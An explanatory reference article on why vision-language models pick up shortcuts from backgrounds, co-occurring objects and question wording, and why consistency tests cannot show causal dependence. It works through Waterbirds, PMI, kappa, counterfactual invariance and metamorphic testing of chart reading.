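# Spurious correlations and shortcuts in image-text models: why consistent answers do not show causal reasoning

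## Image-text models, spurious correlations and shortcuts

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and either answers in text or scores how well the two match. People use these models to ask questions about photographs, read documents and sort pictures into categories. A model can reach a correct answer by using the object the question is about, or by using the background or the wording of the question. Much of the research on their reliability concerns the errors they make when the background or wording is misleading.

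### From image and question to answer

Most current models have three parts. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, turns the picture into a list of vectors. A small connecting network converts those vectors into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. Its encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. The connecting network merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one image token, so a picture of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 256 image tokens. The language model receives these and the question's tokens as a single sequence and predicts the answer one token at a time. It thus computes the probability of an answer given the image and the question, written p(answer | image, question).

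Much of an image-text model's ability to answer questions can come from its language model. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined a vision encoder to a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They kept both fixed and trained only a connecting network of about 50 million parameters. Nearly all of the combined model's parameters were therefore trained on text alone. It correctly answered 56.8% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with pictures from many academic subjects.

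Image-text models start their training on images paired with text. CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model whose image encoder many later systems reuse, learned from pictures and their captions. Its training raises the similarity score between an image and its own caption and lowers the score between that image and the other captions in the batch (Qu and Xie, 2025, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*). CLIP can then classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picking the best match. Models that answer in text go through further training stages. For its Qwen3-VL models, Qwen (2025) first trained only the connecting network, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material. It then trained all the parts together on roughly a trillion tokens, which included questions about pictures.

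Training reduces the loss, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This loss depends only on that probability, so any part of the input that makes the answer easier to predict lowers the loss.

### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is any input feature that can push a model toward a particular answer, such as an object, a background, text in the image, or the wording of the question. A core feature is a cue that makes the correct answer correct, such as the cow when the question is whether there is a cow. Whether a feature is core depends on the question. If the question is what the cow is standing on, the grass is the core feature.

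A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between an answer and a cue that does not make the answer correct. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, use nearly the same definition, in which an attribute occurs together with the label in training but has no causal relation to it. Such a cue can still be useful. An open umbrella is decent evidence of rain, although people also carry umbrellas in sunshine and the umbrella does not make the weather rainy.

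A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and works only while that correlation holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known account of the idea, classifies decision rules by how widely they generalize. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind. Shortcuts work on both kinds of data but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works.

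Their demonstration is a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with that layout but no better than chance when the positions changed, so it had learned to classify by location. Classifying by shape would also have solved the original task, as would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. No test with the original layout could have shown which of the three rules the network used.

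The same review gives examples from practice. Image classifiers failed to recognise cows on beaches, and one labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on X-rays from others. It had learned to identify the hospital from signs such as a metal token in the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues concede that people have to judge which rule counts as "intended". That judgement is easy for a cow or a lung, but for many real tasks nobody can write the intended rule down.

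### Waterbirds

The standard test case for background shortcuts comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

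*ExMap* (2024) lists the training counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A rule based only on the background would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images, or 95%. On the balanced test set, it would be right half the time.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on this set. It had no text input, but the same design can be used with models that do. Average test accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in training, but accuracy on the worst of the four groups was only 60.0%. The classifier had reached 100% on the training images of every group, so it had fitted the rare images individually without learning a rule that worked for new ones.

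Mislabelled images probably explain some of that shortfall. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points to a known error in Waterbirds, where three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds, and adds results on a corrected version. The dataset is also artificial, with a deliberately extreme pairing of birds and backgrounds. It remains in use partly because its bias is well known. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a method for finding unexpected associations in vision-language models, used it as a check and recovered words such as "ocean" and "trees" without using labels. CLIP also has trouble with Waterbirds. In tests of a correction method, *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) still found a gap of almost 6 points between average and worst-group accuracy under the prompt that gave the highest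 worst-group accuracy. The gap was 17 to 20 points when the prompts described the backgrounds as "fluid" and "ground" instead of water and land.

### Why training favours shortcuts

On the Waterbirds training set, a model that predicts only from how common each type of bird is has an average loss of 0.54 (in natural logarithms). The best possible predictor that uses only the background has a loss of 0.17. A model can therefore achieve most of the possible reduction in loss without learning anything about the bird, and the background rule fails on only 240 training images.

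One of Sagawa and colleagues' runs fits this account. When they stopped ordinary training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the rule of using only the background would produce.

The loss explains why a model uses the background at all, but not why it keeps doing so when the bird is a more reliable cue. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They made images containing a circle and a square whose colours both carried information about the label, and varied the sizes of the shapes. A ResNet-18 classifier relied more on the larger shape when the two were equally predictive. When the circle was four times as large as the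 square, the classifier relied more on the circle even when the circle was less predictive. Backgrounds fill most of a photograph, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks use them in place of smaller foreground objects. In their synthetic experiments, the bias towards more available features grew with the depth of the network and was nearly absent in linear models. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a related pattern for handwritten digits with an added patch, where a larger patch made the shortcut more available.

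Making models bigger does not reliably stop them from using shortcuts. Across 194 CLIP-type models, Sarridis and colleagues found almost no relation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy when both the background and nearby objects were misleading (a rank correlation of 0.05). Larger and better-filtered training sets did help.

To study this on web-scale data, researchers need a measure of how strongly two things go together. The usual one is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

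PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]

The denominator is how often a and b would appear together if they were independent. A PMI of zero means they appear together exactly that often, and a positive value means more often. For waterbirds and water in the Waterbirds training set, p(a, b) is 1,057/4,795, or 0.220. Waterbirds make up 0.232 of the images and water backgrounds 0.259, so the denominator is their product, 0.060. The ratio is 3.67, and its natural logarithm is 1.30. For waterbirds on land, the same calculation gives −2.69. PMI measures only association. Webbed feet would also have a high PMI with waterbirds, but they are part of the bird, so someone still has to decide which associations are spurious.

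Qu and Xie computed PMI for pairs of words in the 400 million captions of LAION-400M, a public training set. They then generated 200,000 images that each combined an object class with a second concept, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on those captions could name the class. Accuracy correlated closely with PMI (0.97), and differed by 14 percentage points between the top and bottom 5% of pairs. PMI divides by the words' individual frequencies, so the result doesn't merely show that rare objects are hard to recognise. Generated images may have oddities of their own, but the gap was still 10 points in a second experiment that used real photographs with a small picture of another object pasted in. Every photograph had something pasted into it, so the pasting itself cannot account for the difference. The evidence is weaker on another point, because it assumes that words in a caption stand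 for things in the image.

### Kinds of cue in image-text models

A model that takes both text and images can learn shortcuts from more sources than the Waterbirds classifier could. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) identifies 124 distinct spurious correlations from errors that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made on ordinary questions about pictures. The paper's examples cover the first two kinds of shortcut below.

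- The background scene. A model describes a person as wet because the person is near a lake.
- Co-occurring objects. A model describes someone as skiing who is only walking with ski poles. About a third of the 124 correlations were of this kind.
- Text inside the image. *Sparse Shortcuts* (2026) describes a photograph of a package with no legible expiry date. Asked for the date, the model LLaVA answered "17 02 2020", probably because "17 oz" appeared on the package.
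- The wording of the question. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes keyword shortcuts, in which a noun or a colour word in the question leads straight to a common answer and the spatial relation that the question asks about plays no part. Qu and Xie found that a LLaVA model answered "yes" more often when the concepts in the question had a high PMI. They measured this on questions whose true answer was yes, so easier recognition of familiar combinations could explain part of it.
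- The format of the test. In a multiple-choice test the answer options may give something away by their phrasing or their order. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) therefore includes a control that shows a model the four options with no question and no media, and another that changes the order of the options.

When Lee and colleagues removed the pictures from the MMMU-Pro questions, their model still answered 42.3% correctly from the text alone, compared with the 12.2% expected from random guessing. Not all of these correct answers relied on shortcuts, because some questions in such tests can be answered from subject knowledge without the picture.

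The list could include more visual features. *MM-SPUBENCH* (2024), a set of 2,400 questions built to expose spurious correlations, has nine visual categories, including texture, colour, lighting and camera angle.

### Causal reasoning and consistency

"Causal reasoning" has two meanings in this field, and a model can meet one without the other. In the first, the model's answer depends causally on the relevant evidence, so it would change if that evidence changed and everything else stayed fixed. In the second, the model reasons correctly about causes and effects in the scene, such as why a glass broke or what would fall if someone removed a shelf. A model whose answer "cow" depends on the cow in the picture meets the first meaning without reasoning about causes and effects. A model can also say "the cat knocked it over" because cats and broken glasses appear together in captions. That answer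 sounds like a causal explanation but may not depend on what the cat is doing in the picture.

This reference is mainly about causal dependence, which here means that the cow in an image causes the answer "cow". Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, illustrates the idea with a hiring study. Faculty members received identical résumés under the name John or Jennifer and favoured John. Since only the name differed, it caused the preference. For an image classifier, the equivalent question is whether the cow's body or the grassland produced the label "cow".

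Testers often measure consistency, a simpler property, which means giving the same answer to inputs that have the same correct answer. A tester might reword a question or crop a photograph slightly, then compare the model's answers before and after the change. Consistency tests are attractive because they can use any set of unlabelled images. The tester has to know that the correct answer has not changed, but not what it is.

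If a model answers "yes" to a question and "no" to a faithful rewording of it, at least one answer is wrong, so contradictions set a minimum error rate. A model that contradicts itself on 20 of 100 such pairs has given at least 20 wrong answers out of 200, or 10%, whatever the pictures show. Agreement on the other 80 pairs does not limit how many of those answers are wrong, since two matching answers can both be wrong. Even when both are right, the model may have reached them for different reasons.

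## Why two matching answers need not share a reason

A model small enough to work through by hand can give two correct, matching answers for different reasons. It computes a score for each photograph from two cues:

score = 2o + 2b − 1.5

The value o is the visible evidence of a cow, from 0 for none to 1 for a cow in plain view. The value b is 1 if the background is a pasture and 0 if not. The model answers "cow" when the score is above zero and "no cow" otherwise.

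### Removing one cue at a time

A photograph of a distant cow in a pasture (o = 0.2, b = 1) scores 0.9. A photograph of a close cow on a beach (o = 1, b = 0) scores 0.5. Both get the correct answer, "cow", so a consistency test would count the pair as a pass.

Removing each cue in turn shows what produced each answer. Without its cow, the pasture photograph still scores 0.5 and the model answers "cow". If the cow stays and sand replaces the pasture, the score drops to −1.1 and the answer becomes "no cow", so the original answer depended on the pasture. The answer for the beach photograph depended on the cow, because the score without the cow is −1.5.

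| Photograph | Score | Without the cow | Without the pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant cow in pasture | 0.9, "cow" | 0.5, "cow" | −1.1, "no cow" |
| Close cow on beach | 0.5, "cow" | −1.5, "no cow" | no pasture to remove |
| Empty pasture | 0.5, "cow" | no cow to remove | −1.5, "no cow" |
| Close cow in pasture | 2.5, "cow" | 0.5, "cow" | 0.5, "cow" |

With an empty pasture, the reliance on background produces an error. A tester who compares only photographs that contain cows will never see it.

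A cue is necessary for an answer if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if it produces the answer when the other cues are gone. In the photograph of the distant cow, the pasture is both necessary and sufficient for the answer "cow", and the cow itself is neither. In the beach photograph, the cow is both. Whether a cue is necessary or sufficient therefore depends on the picture, and a model has no single reason for answering "cow" across all its inputs.

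Patil, Maharana and Bansal (2023), in *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization*, apply the idea of sufficiency to models that answer questions about pictures. They compress a trained model's internal features until mostly the simplest predictive ones remain, and treat those as spurious. They also propose a score for how far these features suffice for the model's predictions. The method depends on the simple features being spurious, but a feature that isn't spurious, such as the outline of a cow, may be simple too.

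### When either cue would do

In the last row of the table, a close cow in a pasture, the model outputs "cow" with both cues present, with the cow alone and with the pasture alone. The answer changes only when both are removed. Each cue is sufficient for the answer and neither is necessary, which philosophers call overdetermination.

A tester who removes one cue at a time and records only the answers would conclude that neither cue matters. More likely, the tester changes only the background, sees the same answer and concludes that the model ignores backgrounds, even though it still answers "cow" for an empty field. This mistake is easy to make because close shots of cows in pastures are likely to be the most common cow photos in an ordinary collection.

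Removing cues in every combination solves the problem, but each added cue doubles the number of versions needed of each picture, from four with two cues to 1,024 with ten.

A tester who can read the model's score will notice the pasture's influence even though the answer stays the same, because removing either cue from the close cow in the pasture lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5. But checking the score fails for some models. Suppose another model uses only the larger of the two cues, with the score 2 × max(o, b) − 1.5. The close cow in the pasture then scores 0.5 whether both cues are present or either one is removed.

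These two models give the same answer to every photograph. Both always answer "cow" for a pasture, and elsewhere they answer "cow" only when o is above 0.75. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) make the same point in *Beyond accuracy* with two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which go through different steps but always return the same list. They conclude that similar output is necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. For most testers this ambiguity is harmless, since models that always give the same answers also make the same mistakes. The harm comes from models that match on the test pictures but differ on others.

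### How much agreement chance produces

Answers can also match without having anything to do with each other. Suppose two unrelated sources each answer "yes" to 81% of the questions in a test. Both say "yes" to 0.81 × 0.81, or 65.6%, of the questions, and both say "no" to 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%. They agree 69% of the time. In general, if the two rates of "yes" are p₁ and p₂, the agreement to expect by chance is:

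p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960 that researchers first used to compare human raters. With p_o for the observed agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. If the two sources above agreed on 80% of the questions, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or about 0.35. If each had said "yes" half the time, the same 80% would give a kappa of 0.60. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of false statements by audio-language models, reports both kappa and raw agreement when it compares two sets of labels, because raw agreement does not account for chance.

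In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa as a rate of copying. If one source copies the other's answer some of the time and otherwise answers independently, with the same overall rate of "yes", kappa equals the share of copied answers. A kappa of 0.35 is what copying 35% of the answers would produce.

That reading fails when the two rates differ. If one source always answers "yes" and the other does not, kappa is zero. If both always answer "yes", they agree perfectly, but kappa is undefined because its formula divides by zero. Small samples also make kappa imprecise. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval spanned about 0.2 even with 400 trials. When they reanalysed published comparisons, the gap between people and machines held up, but many of the reported differences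 between vision models were too small to be statistically significant.

Researchers often apply kappa to errors instead of answers. They score each response as right or wrong and check whether two systems fail on the same items. *Beyond accuracy* introduced this measure for image classifiers. Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. Their agreement with people was close to chance on line drawings and on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares 20 models that answer questions about images with the consensus of human viewers. To check again for chance agreement, it simulates 100 responders for each model, with the same accuracy as the model but randomly placed errors. When viewers set their own pace, the models' agreement with them was modest, and disagreement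 among the viewers did not explain this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends the measure to use the probabilities that language models assign to their answers.

Correcting for chance does not remove agreement that comes from a shared shortcut. For example, a model might use only the background, answering "cow" for every pasture and "no cow" for every other scene, whether or not a cow is present. Given two photographs of each of 100 scenes, 50 of them pastures, its answers would match on all 100 pairs and split evenly between "cow" and "no cow". Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, would be 1.

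### How much a passed test should count

A passed consistency test is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model uses a causal rule, in which the answer depends on the cow, or a shortcut. The causal rule would pass the test with probability 0.95 and the shortcut with probability 0.90. After one pass:

P(causal | pass) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

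The tester has moved from 50% to 51%. That change depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, here 1.06, not on how high they are.

A pass rate of 0.90 for a shortcut is realistic. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water. A rule that uses only the background would give two randomly chosen waterbirds the same answer about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

Now suppose the tester separates the cues, for instance by showing the same bird on both water and land, and the shortcut passes with probability only 0.10. One pass then raises the probability of the causal rule to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or 90%. If the tester had initially given the causal rule a 20% chance, a pass on the ordinary test would raise that to only 21%, while a pass on the test with separated cues would raise it to 70%.

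Repeating the weak test is a poor substitute for a stronger one. Even if every result were independent, the tester would need 41 passes in a row to raise their confidence from 50% to 90%. The results are probably not independent, because a shortcut that works on one pair of images of cows in pastures will work on the next pair for the same reason, so a thousand such pairs may provide little more evidence than one.

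A tester learns more from failures. Under the first set of numbers, the causal rule fails 5% of the time and the shortcut 10%, so a single failure lowers the probability of the causal rule from 50% to 33%. When the cues are separated, a single failure lowers that probability to about 5%.

### Many rules fit the same data

Several rules can fit the same training images perfectly, as with the network that sorted stars from moons. Testing on held-out images from the same source cannot show the tester which rule the model learned.

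*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary details of training. One of the paper's examples is a simple epidemic model in which early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Here β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 5, so early case counts cannot show which pair is correct. In the paper's simulation, parameter values that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

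Image classifiers behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices in training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same images. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict which copies would do well on the pixelated ones.

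On average, two of these networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images, despite their nearly identical accuracy. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, they disagreed on 51%, compared with 25% on ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Part of that increase is unsurprising, since the networks were right on only 26% of ObjectNet and had more chances to give different wrong answers. But their accuracies on ObjectNet also varied more than random errors would explain, so some networks had learned rules that worked better there.

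The paper's clearest evidence on shortcuts comes from text. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, and all scored between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. The correlation between those associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Versions with similar test scores therefore relied on a gender shortcut to very different degrees, so a tester who examined one would have learned little about the others.

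Sometimes a spurious cue improves accuracy on data like the training set, so underspecification does not explain every shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks may reflect information that the rest of the image lacks. If so, the most accurate model for such data has to use them, and retraining with another seed would not remove the shortcut. Similarly, when the distant cow is barely visible, the pasture adds information, and a model that ignored the pasture would score worse on ordinary photographs.

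Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trace the ambiguity to the labels, which give the answer but no reason for it. They trained networks to tell drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads, then tested them on plain triangles and circles. After 50 training images, networks trained on labels alone averaged 59% on the shapes, not far above chance. Networks also given a marked region showing the relevant part of each head averaged 77%. With 1,000 images, the averages were 85% and 92%. The plain shapes look different from the drawings, which may account for some of the errors, but this does not explain the gap between the two kinds of training, because all the networks were tested on the same shapes.

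### What a stress test should check

D'Amour and colleagues call tests that probe behaviour which ordinary accuracy leaves open "stress tests". One kind changes a single feature of an input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define exactly what such a test should establish. Let Z be something that should not affect the answer, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed fixed. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that changing Z alone never changes the output of the predictor f:

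f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

This has to hold for any two values z and z′, and for every input outside a set of probability zero.

If Z is the background, invariance requires the cow model to give the same answer in a pasture as on a beach, for every cow and for every scene without one. A close cow passes, with scores of 2.5 and 0.5, but the distant cow fails, with scores of 0.9 and −1.1. Every scene with o at or below 0.75 also fails, including the empty ones. A tester who tried only close cows would wrongly conclude that the model was invariant.

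Ordinary datasets never contain both versions of a scene, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that a tester can check without them. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. When the label records whether a cow stood in front of the camera, the label causes the image. The model's outputs should then have the same distribution on every background among pictures with cows, and likewise among pictures without. With product reviews, the input can cause the label, because the text of a review leads readers to vote it helpful. If the review's sentiment and its votes also have a common cause, such as the type of product, the prediction should be independent of sentiment across all reviews, without grouping them by votes.

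They tested the distinction by training text classifiers with a penalty for violating one condition or the other, then changing the irrelevant feature and counting how many predictions flipped. On synthetic data where the label caused the text, the penalty that matched this causal direction reduced flips to 1.4%. The other penalty reduced them to 2.8% at best, with a large loss of accuracy. On real reviews in which the product category influenced the text, the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changed adjectives than it was with no penalty.

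A model can satisfy these conditions without being invariant. For example, a model might recognise brown cows only in pastures and black cows only on beaches. If half the cows on each background are brown, the model finds half the cows on each, so its rates match. But moving any cow to the other background changes the answer. Counterfactual invariance requires the answer for each picture to stay the same, whereas rates can match across groups even when individual answers change, because those changes can cancel out.

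The definition also doesn't require the model to use the right cue, since a model that answers "cow" to everything satisfies it. Veitch and colleagues' classifier gave every input the same label when they made the penalty too strong. They add that extending the method to question answering is not straightforward. With pictures, part of the difficulty is that the irrelevant cues change with the question.

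### When good performance implies a causal model

Under strong enough conditions, behaviour alone proves that an agent has learned about causes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a reward that depends on the state of its environment. Its regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. They prove that if an agent has low regret under a wide enough set of changes to the environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's decisions. The model covers everything that influences the reward. It is exact when regret is zero, and its error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small.

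A simple case shows how the proof works. Without seeing a scene, an agent guesses whether it contains a cow and earns a point for being right. Cows appear in 20% of scenes, so its best guess is "no cow". Someone then announces that they will put a cow in the scene with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The chance of a cow becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.2, which reaches one half at q = 0.375, so a perfect agent switches its guess at that value. An observer who knows only where the switch happens can use it to calculate the original 20%. Repeating this with changes to other variables shows which variables affect which others.

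The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The agent has low regret under every "local" intervention on every variable in the environment, and under every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that looks at nothing else, for example by fixing its value. The variables include hidden ones that influence several others.
- The agent knows which intervention took place. An agent that does equally well without this information also qualifies.
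- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. Labelling a photograph meets this condition.
- Some change in the environment changes the best decision.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how much the reward varies but never its average.

Agreement on a few pairs of photographs does not meet the first condition. Regret measures how far decisions fall short of the best available ones, whereas agreement measures only whether answers match, so a model that is wrong twice in the same way passes. Rewording a question or cropping a picture also changes very little of the scene and leaves the cow and the pasture together. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with a smaller set of changes to reveal some causal knowledge, though less of it. If a model did meet the condition, the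 theorem would not be needed to show that its answer depends on the cow, because a model that sees only the photograph cannot otherwise do well on both empty pastures and beaches with cows.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show what can go wrong without such interventions, using the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each one works out in its usual patients. They construct two internal models that fit all of the AI's behaviour with these patients equally well. The models' predictions differ once a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. Under one model, treatment 1 then succeeds in 80% of patients and treatment 0 in 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. The AI's choice would therefore depend on which model it had learned,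 and no record of its earlier decisions could show which that was.

Later theorems relax some of the conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces low regret on every task with low regret on average, for agents that pursue goals over many steps. But Nayebi points out that good performance forces an agent to make only the distinctions its tasks test. If no task separates cows from pastures, good performance doesn't show that the agent distinguishes them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that when an agent chooses actions only for their immediate results, even optimal choices place no useful bounds on what it has learned about how its environment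 works.

Even an agent that meets every condition of the original theorem may not use a causal model internally, though an observer can reconstruct one by querying it. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects to the term "world model" for this reason. The two cow models, for example, agree on every photograph even though one adds its cues and the other takes the larger, so an observer cannot tell from their answers alone which is which.

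## What invariance tests miss and equivariance tests add

In an invariance test, the tester changes something irrelevant to the question, such as a chart's style, and checks that the answer stays the same. In an equivariance test, the tester changes something relevant and checks that the answer changes by a known amount. For example, if the tester doubles every value in a chart, the correct reading of each bar doubles too. Neither test requires the tester to know the correct answer.

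### Relations between answers

Both tests are forms of metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for programs whose correct output is unknown or hard to establish. The tester runs the program on an input and on a modified version of it, then checks a relation that any correct program must satisfy. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou et al., 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the example of a sentiment classifier, which should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. The survey points out that tests like this miss a model that repeats the same false statement under every rewording.

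Some test suites contain only invariance relations. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) uses six transformations of underwater images, including rotation, shear and downsampling, to test a model that lists and counts objects. None of the transformations should change the output, so a model that counted every object twice could pass all six.

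The relation can also be wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) covers 561,267 groups of related inputs, and many of the apparent failures were false alarms. Some came from vague instructions for changing the text, others from poor automatic comparison of meanings. Running the failed groups ten times did not separate real failures from false alarms, since about 21% of the real failures and 23% of the false alarms recurred in every run. Charts drawn by a program largely avoid this problem, because the program determines both the correct answer and how an edit changes it.

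### Which misreadings an edit can reveal

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, worked out which errors a given edit can reveal. They consider systematic misreadings, in which the model's answer depends on the correct answer in a fixed way, whatever the style of the chart. Let a be the correct answer and e(a) the model's answer. An edit to the chart's data changes the correct answer to φ(a), where the tester knows the function φ. On the edited chart, the model answers e(φ(a)). The tester has only the model's first answer to go on, and so expects φ(e(a)). The error stays hidden exactly when the two are equal:

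e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a))

Mathematicians say that e and φ commute, meaning that the order in which they apply makes no difference.

Suppose a model adds 5 to every value, so it reads a bar of 10 as 15.

| Edit | Correct answer | Model's answer | Answer the tester expects | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colours and fonts | 10 | 15 | 15 | hidden |
| Add 3 to the data | 13 | 18 | 18 | hidden |
| Double the data | 20 | 25 | 30 | revealed |

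Restyling does not change the correct answer, so φ is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and commutes with every e. An invariance test therefore cannot detect a systematic misreading, no matter how many styles the tester tries. Adding restyling to a set of other edits does not reveal any more of these errors.

Every other edit also misses some errors. A model that reads each bar as twice its height passes the doubling test, because its answer for a bar of height 10 goes from 20 to 40 when the tester doubles the bar. It fails when the tester instead adds 3 to the original height, because it answers 26 rather than the expected 23.

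Scaling and adding together catch every affine error, meaning every error of the form e(a) = αa + β. If the tester multiplies the data by c, the gap between the model's answer and the expected one is:

e(ca) − c·e(a) = β(1 − c)

If the tester adds δ, the gap is:

e(a + δ) − (e(a) + δ) = δ(α − 1)

If c is not 1 and δ is not 0, both gaps are zero only when β = 0 and α = 1, meaning the model reads the chart correctly. The proof also covers a model that ignores the chart and always gives the same number (α = 0), because adding to the data always produces a nonzero gap for such a model.

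The tester has to apply the two edits separately, because a combined edit can miss an error. Suppose a single edit doubles the data and adds 3, and the model's error is e(a) = 2a + 3, so it reads a bar of 10 as 23. The edited bar is 23 units high, and the model reads it as 49. The tester expects 2 × 23 + 3 = 49, so the model passes even though it misread both bars. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that two separate edits always catch at least as much as the same two combined.

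The guarantee also requires exact comparison, but a practical test needs some tolerance. With their 5% tolerance, a model that reads 100 as 108 passes both tests. When the data are doubled, it reads 208, which is less than 4% below the expected 216. Multiplying by ten would reveal the error, because 1,008 is almost 7% below the expected 1,080.

### Mixed-up labels

The answer to a chart question may be a label instead of a number, such as the category with the tallest bar. A systematic error can then be a fixed permutation of the labels. Suppose category A has the tallest bar, but the model always confuses A with B and answers "B". If the tester swaps those two labels on the chart, the correct answer becomes B and the model answers "A". The model is wrong both times but passes the test, because the tester expects the swap to change its first answer, "B", to "A".

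Six labels have 720 permutations, including the correct reading. Swapping A and B misses every permutation that commutes with the swap, which means every permutation that maps that pair onto itself. There are two ways to arrange the pair and 24 ways to arrange the other four labels, so the swap misses 48 permutations. A cyclic relabelling, which turns A into B, B into C and so on, with F becoming A, misses only 6. It detects when a model confuses A with B, because the model answers "A" where the tester expects "C". Khanbayov and Kurban recommend cyclic relabelling for charts with five or more labels. With four labels, the two edits miss the same number of permutations, and with three, the swap misses fewer.

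A cyclic relabelling misses only the permutations that shift every label by the same number of places. A model could plausibly make this mistake by matching each colour in a chart with the next entry in the legend. A tester can catch such shifts by cycling the labels in an order different from the legend's.

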